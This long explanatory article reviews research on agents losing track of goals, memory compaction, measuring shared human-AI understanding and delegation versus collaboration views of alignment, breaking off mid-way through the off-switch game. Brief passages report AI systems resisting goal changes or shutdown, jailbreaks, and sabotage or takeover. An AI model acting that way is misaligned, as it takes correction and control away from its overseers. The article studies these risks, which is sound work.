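An agent can lose track of a task even when no files have changed. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. The models' best attempts were only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

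Models that received all the pieces in one list did about 95 per cent as well as with the original instruction, so the rewording did not cause the drop in performance. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then stick to it. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77 per cent, still well below the 93 per cent it achieved with the original instruction.

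These models date from early 2025 or before, and the effect may be smaller now. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to a gap in understanding the user's intent rather than to a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) still found losses in systems that look up documents, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

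Laban's simulated user reveals her goal slowly but never changes it. Studies of changing goals give mixed results. Rana, Man and colleagues found in *AgentChangeBench* (2025) that GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 per cent of goal changes in airline bookings, while a Gemini model recovered from 48.6 per cent. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote programs over eight turns of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40 to 73 per cent of the programs lost some previously correct behavior, and later turns rarely restored it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that even powerful models have difficulty when a user interrupts a long web task.

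### What agent memory stores

An agent's memory on a long project usually consists of several stores, and each goes out of date in a different way.

| Store | What it contains | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| **Working context** | The current conversation and whatever the agent has read | A file changes after the agent reads it |
| **Summary** | A short version of earlier work | The summary omits an instruction |
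| **Long-term memory** | Facts saved from past sessions | Later events make a fact false |
| **Shared files** | Goals, plans and decisions | People change their minds without changing the file |

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) gives an example of the first. An agent reads that a shop offers free delivery on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent relies on what it read earlier and answers that an order of 60 doesn't qualify.

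A model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a long job approaches that limit, the software has a model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19 per cent of them. It omitted 6 per cent of the instructions about what features to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

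The losses can also build up. In a separate benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, because each summary drew on the one before it. Models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. An agent can also recover what it was building by looking at its files, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation. The researchers did not measure how often the omissions in real sessions led to a bad result.

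Compaction may also harm some of the work itself. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took tasks that agents had completed and had models finish them from a compacted version of the work so far. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested, reached 68.5 per cent accuracy. Compaction may not account for the whole shortfall, because agents sometimes fail without it.

Long-term memories are harder to keep current because something a user says can make an old one false without referring to it. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says he cycles to work every day, and months later says he has broken his leg. An assistant planning his commute should then not suggest cycling. In each of 400 such cases, Chao and colleagues asked models whether the old fact still held, then asked a question that wrongly assumed it did, then made a request that depended on the new situation. The best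 model handled 55.2 per cent of these correctly. Models often found the newer information but didn't act on it.

Better search doesn't solve this, because the memory about cycling is highly relevant to a question about commuting. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which others, so that a change in one can trigger a review of those that depend on it. It also proposes keeping outdated memories as history, since someone may later need to know what was true at the time.

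### A procedure for keeping the record current

The proposed procedure below combines these findings but has not been tested as a whole. Suppose the furniture firm's operations manager gives an agent ten working days to analyse two years of deliveries. She and the agent keep a short record of the goal and of every decision that would be hard to understand without its reason.

| | The goal | A decision from day two |
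|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | Show which suppliers deliver late, so that the firm can replace the worst two | Leave out custom-fabric orders |
| **Status** | Current since day one | Current since day two |
| **Reason** | Late deliveries lead to cancelled orders | Those orders are slow because of the fabric, which is not the supplier's fault |
| **Owner** | Operations manager | Operations manager |
| **Authority** | Only she may change it | The agent may propose a change, she decides |

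The record should be brief. It need not describe the spreadsheet, which the agent can open, or recount every conversation. Lindley and colleagues suggest keeping any reasoning without which a decision would be hard to assess later. The record should also include standing limits, such as "publish nothing before I have seen it", because summaries omit these instructions most often. When an entry no longer applies, the agent moves it to a separate history file so that it won't mistake the entry for a current instruction in a later session.

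The agent rereads the record and checks whether each reason still holds when:

- somebody mentions a new purpose, audience or deadline;
- the software compacts the conversation, or a new session or person takes over;
- the record conflicts with the data or with what someone has just said;
- the next step would be hard to undo, or other people will build on it.

The manager should also set aside a few minutes each week to check that understanding is still shared, because the machine-learning team's views diverged while everyone thought they agreed. Software can do part of this checking. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that runs when a coding session starts and warns the agent if someone has changed the code without updating its documentation.

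One named person owns the goal, with a deputy for when she is away. The agent may mark the goal as doubtful and draft a new version, but the draft doesn't count until the owner confirms it. Otherwise the agent could revise the goal to fit the work it has already done. A colleague who wants something different has to ask the owner, because an agent that accepts changes from everybody may end up with a goal that nobody chose. After the owner confirms a change, restating the whole brief in a fresh session is probably safer than adding a correction to a long conversation. This extrapolates from Laban and colleagues' experiment, in which models did much better with all the information in one message.

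A handoff has to let the next person or session continue without the conversation. It should contain:

- the current goal and the date it last changed;
- what is finished, and who checked it and how;
- the decisions still in force, with their reasons and any alternative that somebody rejected;
- what remains uncertain;
- the next step, and what the recipient may decide alone.

The recipient then states the next step and one thing that must not happen. If either is wrong, the sender can correct it before any work depends on it.

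### The delivery project, day by day

On day six, the firm decides to keep all its suppliers. The manager tells the agent, "Use the delivery figures for the website instead, so customers can see how long they'll wait." The table compares what might happen with and without the procedure, assuming a competent agent and a busy manager in both cases.

| Day | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
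|---|---|---|
| **2** | They agree in conversation to leave out custom-fabric orders. The agent notes the rule but not the reason. | The agent records the rule and the reason. |
| **6** | The agent switches to measuring the time from order to delivery. Nobody mentions custom orders, so they stay out. The goal file doesn't change. | The agent drafts a new goal and the manager confirms it. The agent sees that the reason for leaving out custom orders concerned blame, and asks whether to bring them back. She says yes. |
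| **8** | A compaction drops her instruction to publish nothing before she has seen it. | After the compaction, the agent rereads the record, which contains that instruction. |
| **9** | A new session reads the old goal and adds a ranking of late suppliers to the web page. | The new session reads the handoff note and continues with the page. |
| **10** | The agent publishes the page. The manager notices the ranking and removes it, but doesn't notice the missing orders. | The manager reviews the page, with separate waiting times for standard and custom orders, and approves it. |

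Suppose standard orders take five weeks on average, and custom orders, for which customers choose their own fabric, take eleven and make up 30 per cent of sales. Without the procedure, the website lists five weeks for every order. The true average is $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 11 = 6.8$ weeks, and customers with custom orders wait an average of six weeks longer than the listed time. Every figure on the page is a correct average of the orders the agent included, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal that it had left out custom orders.

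The procedure might take the manager half an hour over the two weeks, which would be too much for a job that lasts an afternoon. It also depends on the agent recognising that the goal has changed. Her message on day six makes the change fairly plain, but if she had said only that the web designer would like the figures by Friday, the agent might have missed it, as models often did in Chao and colleagues' tests. The weekly check would then have been the next chance to catch it. The record helps only if it includes the reason as well as the rule. An agent that reads only "leave out custom-fabric orders" cannot tell that the rule depended on a goal the firm has dropped.

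## Measuring whether understanding is shared

In the version of the delivery project without a written record, the manager and the agent worked together smoothly for ten days. If someone had asked them on day eight whether they understood each other, both would probably have said yes, even though the manager assumed that the web page covered every order and the agent was leaving out almost a third of them.

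A finished job is weak evidence of shared understanding, because a pair can succeed without it. The job may be easy, one partner may be able to do it alone, or the mistakes may be obvious enough for the partners to fix one by one. Failure is ambiguous too, since partners who understand each other well may still lack a file they need.

Satisfaction is weak evidence that understanding is shared. In one experiment, clarifying questions made people feel better understood, but also made them more willing to accept faulty recommendations. Psychologists measure this feeling and call it perceived mutual understanding. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* notes that it correlates with performance in human teams, but people can still be wrong in believing that they share an understanding.

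Polite acknowledgements can also mislead. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had one partner describe baskets for the other to find. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played both parts, the finder typically confirmed each description by repeating all of it, while human finders mostly typed "got it" or "ok". The GPT-5.2 finder sometimes chose the wrong basket even after the two copies of the model had gone through a correction.

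### Four measures and what they miss

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. A researcher can find only what she thinks to ask about, and her questions may change the model she is studying. In the review's example, asking a driver how fast a car accelerates suggests to the driver that acceleration matters.

Studies of human teams often use ratings of how closely concepts are related, like those the Singaporean soldiers gave. A program called Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network, keeping a direct link between two concepts only if no chain of closer links joins them. If two people's networks have 20 links each and share 12, they contain 28 different links between them, so their similarity is 12/28, or 0.43.

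A link shows that someone thinks two things are related, but not how. The manager and the agent might both link "custom orders" to "late deliveries". She might do so because the fabric takes time, and the agent because it has inferred that suppliers neglect those orders. Their networks would match, but they would disagree about whether to blame the supplier. An agent can rate hundreds of pairs in a minute, but the ratings are generated text like its other answers, and they are useful only if they help predict what it does.

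Shared models are meant to help partners anticipate each other, so asking each partner to predict the other's next move is a more direct test. The tester pauses the work, collects the predictions and compares them with what happens. A high score may only mean that some moves are very common and therefore easy to guess, a problem that also affected the Map Task study. Accurate predictions also don't show that the work is correct, because a partner can correctly predict the other's mistakes.

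The classic sign of common ground is that partners need less effort to communicate as they repeat similar tasks. A tester can measure this by counting words, turns and clarifying questions. If these counts fall while accuracy holds steady or rises, the partners are probably relying on something they worked out earlier. But people also say less when they have given up on being understood, and an agent says less when someone tells it to be brief.

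The tester can also change the task and watch how the pair recovers. She might tell only the manager that the page should now show waiting times in days instead of weeks, then check whether the agent hears about it and whether the right steps change. She should also count the steps that changed unnecessarily, because an agent that redoes everything after any message would never miss an update. Each test covers only one kind of disturbance. Recovery may also be slow because a message went astray, or quick because of a well-kept record more than either partner's understanding.

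### Ten predictions and ten facts

For an invented example, the tester writes ten questions about what each partner would do in the delivery project. Each has two answers that are equally likely in advance, such as whether the agent would leave out an order with no delivery date or ask about it. The manager predicts the agent correctly on 7, and the agent predicts her correctly on 8. Guessing would give 5 on average, so the tester corrects for chance:

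$$\frac{0.7 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.4, \qquad \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6.$$

A guesser would average 0 on this scale, and perfect prediction scores 1.

The tester also gives both partners ten statements about the task to mark true or false. They agree on nine. She then checks the statements against the delivery notes, the software settings and the web designer's instructions, and finds that three of the nine shared answers are wrong. For example, both partners believe the "delivered" column gives the day an order reached the customer, but it actually gives the day the order left the warehouse. Because they disagree on the tenth statement, one of them must be right about it. They therefore agree on 90 per cent of the statements, but one partner is right on seven and the other on six.

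They should fix the three shared errors first, starting with the delivery dates, because every figure on the page depends on them. Neither partner has a reason to question what the other confirms, so further conversation may only make them more confident. Getting better at predicting each other would help them work together more smoothly, but the result would still be wrong.

The prediction scores are also much less certain. Someone who guesses gets at least 7 out of 10 about 17 per cent of the time and at least 8 about 5 per cent, so the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 means very little. The false facts are specific errors, so the partners can correct them today. They should then settle the tenth statement and look at the manager's three wrong predictions. A wrong prediction about the order of the agent's columns can wait, but if she expected it to ask about missing dates and it silently drops those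 orders, she needs to know before it publishes anything.

The review also describes measures by the psychologist Nancy Cooke that allow for team members knowing different things. They include testing each member on her own role, testing her on her teammates' roles, and checking whether at least one person knows each important fact. For example, the manager can leave file formats to the agent as long as it gets them right and she knows to ask it.

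### The puzzle benchmark

Poelitz and colleagues combined several measures in a puzzle adapted from research on pairs of people. A helper sees a target pattern of four pieces but not the full set. A worker has all 24 pieces, many of them similar, but can't see the target. They communicate by typing. After a practice puzzle, they solve four more, with up to five minutes for each. The same four pieces return in new arrangements, so a pair that names one "the spiral" can reuse the name, and could learn to ignore the other 20 pieces.

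The researchers recruited 40 people and paired each with GPT-4.1. Half the people played the helper and half the worker. In half of the pairs in each group, the helper also received a snapshot of the worker's board whenever the worker sent a message. Each of the four conditions had ten people.

| | Shared view | No shared view |
|---|---|---|
| **Puzzles solved exactly** | More | Fewer |
| **Accuracy over the trials** | No significant change | No significant change |
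| **Words from human helpers** | Fell | No significant change |
| **Words from GPT-4.1 as helper** | Little change | Fell, but the evidence is borderline |
| **Phrases for pieces that both partners used** | Fell | Fell, but not significantly |
| **Clarifications and repairs** | More | Fewer |

The shared view raised success (p < 0.001), but accuracy did not improve over the trials in either condition. Seeing the board lets a helper catch a mistake after it happens, which requires less understanding than preventing it. In one session, a person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees. When the agent placed the same piece in the next puzzle, the person had to repeat the instruction.

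These pairs wrote about the same amount with and without the shared view, although people who can't see each other's work usually make up for it by talking more. Without the shared view, they mostly accepted what the other had written. When one worker asked the agent whether a placement was right, it replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people asked for less clarification over time because the agent didn't build on their requests. Judged only by the number of questions, this decline would have looked like growing common ground.

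The borderline result in the table is the fall for GPT-4.1's own messages. The paper reports it as significant, but the test statistic (F = 3.91, with 1 and 28 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a conventional p-value of about 0.06. The researchers attribute the fall to a lack of engagement in grounding rather than to greater efficiency.

The shrinking joint vocabulary is harder to interpret. Two partners who have agreed on "the spiral" need fewer phrases, and the agent also used most of the phrases that people used. But the agent kept repeating descriptions as long as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", and people adapted more than the agent did. The software gave each piece a number, which the agent sometimes mentioned, and people began to write instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers were short and unambiguous, but people had to look them up or remember them.

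Poelitz and colleagues stress that these results are specific to GPT-4.1, which is now several generations old. Ten people per condition is a small sample. The researchers did not have pairs of people solve the same puzzles, so their comparison with people relies on earlier experiments, some of which used speech instead of typing.

### Similar tests on newer models

Two experiments from 2026 gave newer models related tasks. In Zeng, Li and colleagues' basket study, 89 pairs matched the same 12 baskets in four rounds and could exchange as many messages as they liked. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners took turns describing ten abstract figures, each of which appeared once per round for five rounds. The table shows how often the finder chose correctly.

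| Pair | Baskets, GPT-5.2 | Abstract figures, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 80% at first, over 90% at the end | 81% at first, 93% at the end |
| **Person and AI** | AI describing: 85% at first, then down about 15 points a round. Person describing: lowest start of all, no significant change | 54% at first, about 70% at the end |
| **Two copies of the AI** | 92% at first, 77% at the end | 56% at first, 99% at the end |

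In both experiments, mixed pairs ended well behind pairs of people. The results conflict for pairs made up of two copies of a model, and the settings may partly explain why. In the basket study, GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning turned off and didn't see the pictures from earlier rounds again. In a few extra sessions with reasoning turned on, two copies still scored between 92 and 100 per cent in the last round. Zeng and colleagues ran each of these variations only once or twice, and never with human partners.

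Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to behave more like a person by using comparisons such as "leaping dancer" and shortening its descriptions over time. Messages in the mixed pairs became as short as those between two people, and accuracy improved a little. But the mixed pairs were still less accurate than the human pairs, and their members reused each other's words less, differences that message length alone would not have shown.

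Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, show how easily an instruction can make effort fall. They paired copies of GPT-5.2 and of the newer GPT-5.5 on the basket task. When the prompt asked the models to be concise but informative, they stayed wordy. When it explicitly told them to shorten their descriptions, GPT-5.5 used 76 per cent fewer words per round. By the fifth round it used fewer than three words per basket, repeated its earlier wording exactly and was 97.5 per cent accurate. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the instruction may not account for the whole effect. Still, a tester should check an agent's settings for a request to be brief before treating short messages as a sign of common ground.

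Training can help models form such shorthand. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that models improved significantly after training on examples of people forming it, though they still fell short of people.

### Inferring a mismatch from actions

All of these tests interrupt the work or need a special task. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, instead infer from people's actions whether their mental models differ. For each team member $i$, a program calculates how likely each possible belief $x_i$ is, given what the member has done:

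$$p(x_i \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; p(x_i) \prod_t \pi_i(a_i^t \mid s^t, x_i).$$

Here $s^t$ is the observable situation at step $t$, $a_i^t$ is the member's action, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that somebody with that belief would take that action. The program picks the most likely belief for each member and reports a mismatch if these beliefs differ.

The method also applies to office work. Suppose the furniture firm's marketing manager skips the postcode column in 90 per cent of jobs if she believes the agent checks postcodes, and in 30 per cent if she believes it doesn't. If the two beliefs start out equally likely and she skips the column in three jobs running, the odds are $(0.9/0.3)^3 = 27$ to 1 that she thinks the agent checks. If the agent doesn't check, they have a mismatch that nobody has mentioned.

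Seo and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks from heart surgery. In one, a trainee anaesthetist has to give protamine, a drug that reverses a blood thinner, in small doses over several minutes. Giving the whole dose at once can put the patient's life at risk. In 155 of 300 simulated operations, the trainee wrongly believed that the whole dose goes in at once. The program detected 119 of these mismatches (76.8 per cent) by the time the surgeon asked for the drug, before the trainee could make the mistake.

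Its overall accuracy at that point was only 66.3 per cent, which implies that it also raised a false alarm in about 65 of the 145 operations without a mismatch. Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake. But half of the simulations had a mismatch. If only one operation in twenty had one, about eleven of every twelve alarms would be false, and surgeons might well start to ignore them.

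In the other task, a nurse fetches either sutures or a scalpel and may have misunderstood which one a colleague wants. The program detected 75.9 per cent of mismatches from the first few steps and 98.5 per cent from the whole sequence, by which time the nurse had usually delivered the wrong item. All the data were synthetic, and the program had an exact model of how people with each belief would behave. Nobody has such a model of a real manager, although a firm could estimate some of it from logs.

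Messages can also give early signs of trouble. In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2023) analysed chat from 29 human teams to estimate how well people used what their teammates told them. Estimates based on the first quarter of the messages explained about 8 per cent of the variation in final performance, which is useful for research but too little for judging a single team.

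### Changing what each side knows

Measuring the mental models that partners already have does not show whether those models cause good or bad results. Walsh and Feigh (2023), at Georgia Tech, addressed this in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* by controlling what each partner knew. They gave people a map-based decision task with a full account of the task and the AI, an incomplete account of the task, or an incomplete account of both. A quiz checked that people had taken in what they were told. The AI tried to maximise either the team's score or only its own, and Walsh and Feigh treated this as the difference between having and lacking a model of the team.

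| What was incomplete | Score | Time per task | Clicks to get information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The person's task model** | 12.8% lower | No significant change | No significant change |
| **The person's task and team models** | 22.2% lower | No significant change | No significant change |
| **The AI's team model** | 5.3% lower, not significant | 8.3 seconds longer | 5.2 more |

The person's knowledge of the AI mainly affected the score, while whether the AI took account of the person mainly affected the effort needed to reach it. People who understood an AI that took no account of them could compensate, but they spent longer and looked up more information. People who didn't understand an AI that did take account of them put in less effort, and they scored lower and less consistently than pairs with models on both sides. Walsh (2023) similarly concludes in her dissertation, *Shared Mental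 Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, that two-way models improved team performance, whereas leaving one partner to do all the adjusting had mixed effects.

This is better evidence about causes than the correlations from human teams, because the researchers set the differences themselves. However, an AI that pursues its own score has a different goal as well as less knowledge of its partner, so the conflict of goals may explain the extra time and clicks. Walsh and Feigh also called the findings preliminary. Narayanan and Feigh write in *Influence of Human-AI Team Structuring on Shared Mental Models* that most such studies treat people and AI as peers. The results may not apply to a manager with authority over her agent.

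In another experiment in the series, people judged an AI's accuracy fairly well on average, but tended to sort its performance into a few levels, such as good and bad, instead of using the whole rating scale. A manager who rates her agent "good" every week may not notice that it has become somewhat worse.

### Measuring what the pair adds

Measures of synergy ask whether a person and an AI do better together than apart. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define it strictly, so that the joint decision has to be right more often than the person alone and also more often than the AI alone. They sort decisions by whether the person, the AI and the final answer were right. If the final answer always follows the two partners when they agree, only their disagreements matter. The pair beats the AI when

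$$N(\text{AI wrong, final right}) > N(\text{AI right, final wrong}),$$

where $N$ counts disagreements. The same rule with "person" in place of "AI" says when the pair beats the person.

Suppose the bookkeeper and an agent each judge the same 100 invoices as correct or faulty. Both are right on 65, only she is right on 10, only the agent is right on 20, and both are wrong on 5. Working alone, she would get 75 right and the agent 85. If she keeps her own answer on 8 of the 10 invoices where only she is right, and accepts the agent's on 16 of the 20 where only it is right, the pair gets $65 + 8 + 16 = 89$ right. She has corrected the agent 8 times and wrongly overruled it 4 times. If she had kept only 3 of her 10 correct answers, the pair would have got 84 right, one fewer than the agent working alone.

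Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven clinical cases. They found what they call a dominance trap, in which an AI's large advantage discourages the person from correcting it, so the pair gains nothing from the person's knowledge. There could still be synergy despite some overreliance on the AI, as long as the person and the AI tended to make different mistakes.

This measure shows whether the bookkeeper knows when the agent is wrong, which is an important part of her model of the agent. It doesn't test the agent's model of her. It also requires a known right answer, so it can't assess a pair that is still working out its goal.

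Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, try to separate how good people are at solving problems from how good they are at working with AI. Their statistical model adjusts for question difficulty and gives each person two scores, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. In data from 667 people, the two were distinct abilities. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with the AI, but not when working alone. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B raised it by 23.

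Those gains are relative to the person working alone, which is a weaker standard than beating both partners. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that such comparisons can't show whether the AI added to the person's work, replaced it or combined with it to produce something new. The paper still finds signs of real collaboration in Riedl and Weidmann's data. People who benefited more on questions the AI could solve also benefited more on those it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80), which would be surprising if they had only copied its answers.

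A test in a pair's first hour, with no feedback, may underestimate what the two could achieve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed a large meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also got this feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't.

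### A minimal test

The following test combines these measures for a person and an agent who regularly do similar jobs. It takes perhaps an hour the first time. No study has used the full test.

1. **Facts.** List ten true-or-false statements on which the result depends. The person and the agent answer separately, without seeing each other's answers. Someone then checks all ten against the files, the settings or a colleague who knows, including those on which they agree.
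2. **Predictions.** List ten situations that could plausibly go either way. The person predicts what the agent will do, and the agent predicts what she would want. She writes down her own choices before seeing its predictions. To find out what the agent does, run it on a copy of the work instead of asking it.
3. **Repeats.** Over the next three jobs, note every correction and mark those that someone has already made before. Count errors in the results too, so that a pair that has stopped talking doesn't look efficient.
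4. **A change.** In the third job, change one requirement and tell only one partner. List beforehand which steps should change and which should stay the same, then compare. Do this on a copy, or where a mistake is easy to undo.

The team can compare the predictions of a person's usual agent with those of a fresh session of the same agent that has only the written brief. If the fresh session predicts her equally well, the usual agent has learned nothing about her that isn't in the brief. Ten predictions are too few for a reliable score, since a partner would need nine right to make guessing an unlikely explanation. If the team adds ten new situations each month, 20 right out of 30 would be enough.

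The team should act on the individual errors straight away and repeat the test whenever the agent's version or the goal changes. If the team has time for only one step, it should check the facts, because the partners are unlikely to discover a shared mistake by themselves.

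## Alignment as delegation and alignment as collaboration

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want them to, and researchers describe its aim in two main ways. Some want a delegate that carries out what a person has asked, while others want a partner that works out with people what is worth doing. Developers decide which kind of agent to train long before a manager can test how well she and the agent understand each other. Their choice affects what they reward in training, and so what every user can expect from the agent.

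### The delegation framing

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an AI buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. If it buys them because it believes she likes apples, it is aligned but mistaken.

An agent can therefore be aligned with the marketing manager and still have a poor model of her. Learning more about her would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. The definition also covers when to ask her questions, because an aligned AI tries to do what she wants there too. It weighs how much the choice matters to her, how confident it is and how annoying a question would be, and it may misjudge these too. Christiano says that the definition is imprecise, and finds "what she wants" even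 harder to define than "trying".

A person also has many goals that she doesn't want her agent to pursue. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an employer who wants her parents looked after but doesn't intend her employee to do it.

Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, build this restriction into their definition of a delegate. They place a delegate between a tool, which does only what its interface allows, and a fully autonomous AI, which pursues its own goals for as long as it runs. A delegate can make decisions and react to events, but it has no goals outside the tasks someone has given it. It is aligned if it tries to do only what the person intends within those tasks. The person's words set the limits of each task, and the delegate interprets them in context, as a human colleague would.

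Tallinn and Ngo accept that their delegate won't do useful things outside its task or stop the person from making a series of bad choices. They even suggest penalising an AI in training for helpful behavior beyond its task, partly because users can judge whether an action was in scope more easily than they can judge its long-term consequences. They also propose a "principle of deference", under which developers should be wary of building an AI that acts when the person has explicitly told it not to. The principle is deliberately one-sided, so an AI may still refuse an instruction to do something illegal or unethical.

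*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Seth Herd, 2024) applies similar ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Herd calls his target "do what I mean and check". An agent with this target learns what people tend to mean by what they say, without trying to work out what they want in any deeper sense. Herd compares it to a good employee. If her boss asks her to sell more of one product, she doesn't choose a strategy that takes sales away from another. She also doesn't arrange a holiday for him without asking, even if she is sure he longs for one.

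Herd mainly argues that people would not have to solve ethics before building an AI that follows instructions. They could correct it as they went, with its help. An agent that roughly follows instructions will roughly follow an instruction to be honest about itself, and people can use its answers to find mistakes in its training. This works only if AI improves slowly enough for them to ask questions and act on the answers. Herd calls the AI a collaborator in keeping itself aligned, so even a leading case for delegation depends on some collaboration.

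Two related essays argue that instruction-following is a relatively forgiving target. *Giving AIs safe motivations* notes that sabotage, escape and takeover attempts would flagrantly contradict most reasonable instructions. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that small flaws in an AI's values matter most when it has long-term goals and pursues them extremely hard. An agent need not do this to follow instructions safely.

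A year later, Herd was less confident. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he sets out four problems.

| Problem | How it arises | Herd's response |
|---|---|---|
| **Resisting changes** | An agent that must fetch coffee can't do so if somebody gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent that | Rank shutting down on command first, staying open to new instructions second and the current task third |
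| **Deciding whom to obey** | Someone may impersonate the person in charge, or "jailbreak" the model with wording that gets round its safeguards | Give fewer people access and have other systems monitor requests; neither is a full solution |
| **Bad instructions** | A faithful agent carries out foolish or malicious orders, and the danger grows as more people control powerful systems | Limit how many people do, probably through governments |
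| **Mixed training** | Developers also reward refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems, and an agent with memory may come to interpret this mixture in unexpected ways | Make instruction-following the strongest influence, which may or may not be enough |

Herd says the ranked list in the first row is uncomfortably like a clumsy hack. He still thinks instruction-following may be the best realistic option, because developers are already close to it and it is probably easier than training an AI to have good values of its own.

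### The collaboration framing

The collaboration framing comes from several fields and has no single definition like Christiano's. In a 2021 comment in *Nature*, Allan Dafoe and colleagues argued that AI research should pay much more attention to cooperation, including the skills AI systems need to find common ground with people and with each other. Their field, cooperative AI, extends beyond one person and one agent, and includes using AI to help people cooperate with each other.

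In 2024, Hua Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers and described alignment as bidirectional, meaning that developers adapt AI to people while people learn to understand AI, judge it critically and adjust how they work with it. On this view, the bookkeeper who learned which invoices to check was doing part of the alignment.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, questions whether an agent should aim to satisfy a person's preferences at all. They argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people value, and that different people's values conflict. They would instead align an AI with norms that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could negotiate and agree on. Similarly, an accountant helps clients pursue goals they have chosen, but follows accounting rules that no individual client can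 change.

Chen and colleagues, who proposed that people and agents talk about values directly, illustrate why with an example in which John has asked an agent to remind him to exercise. Months later he no longer likes the schedule, and it turns out he still wants to exercise but would like more variety, including swimming. Chen and colleagues distinguish three possible mismatches: between the agent's support and John's needs, between the agent's picture of John and his picture of himself, and between what John does and what he would like to do. They connect the second mismatch with shared mental models. The agent can't inspect John's picture of himself, so it has to ask him.

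### Where the framings differ

The table gives the typical position of each framing. Individual writers differ, and the collaboration texts say less about some of these points.

| | Delegation | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the goal?** | The person, through what she tells the agent | The person and the agent work it out, usually with the person deciding |
| **May it change during the work?** | Yes, when she gives a new instruction | Yes, and the agent may suggest the change |
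| **What counts as failure?** | The agent pursues something she didn't ask for | Also a goal she later regrets, or a misunderstanding on either side |
| **Who answers for the result?** | Whoever delegated the task, and the developer for the agent's design | The same people, but it is harder to trace who decided what |
| **What does the agent do when it disagrees?** | It says so and may refuse, but doesn't act against her orders | It argues and offers alternatives; what happens if nobody gives way depends on the design |

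John's schedule shows how much the definition of failure matters. If the agent keeps reminding him about exercises he no longer likes, Christiano would call it aligned but misinformed, whereas Chen and colleagues would call the situation misaligned. A developer who uses Christiano's definition can concentrate on what the agent is trying to do and treat gaps in its knowledge of John as ordinary product problems, which keeps the most dangerous failures separate from the merely irritating ones. A developer who uses Chen and colleagues' definition also has to find out whether John's wishes have changed, which is more useful to John but makes "alignment" a much broader term.

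Both framings leave open who should have authority. Tallinn and Ngo stress that an AI can only be aligned with somebody in particular. A developer wants it to obey the user within the developer's terms, and a government wants it to obey both the user and the developer within the law. Tallinn and Ngo regard whom the AI should serve and who is responsible for its behavior as political questions, which better training cannot answer.

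### The off-switch game

Both framings need an agent that lets a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies when an agent would have a reason to allow this, using a simple relative of the assistance game. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether it should go ahead.

Suppose the agent wants to send the furniture firm's customers a discount code. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this is worth 1 to the manager and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −2, because the code might undercut a deal with a shop. Acting at once is worth

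$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-2) = -0.2.$$

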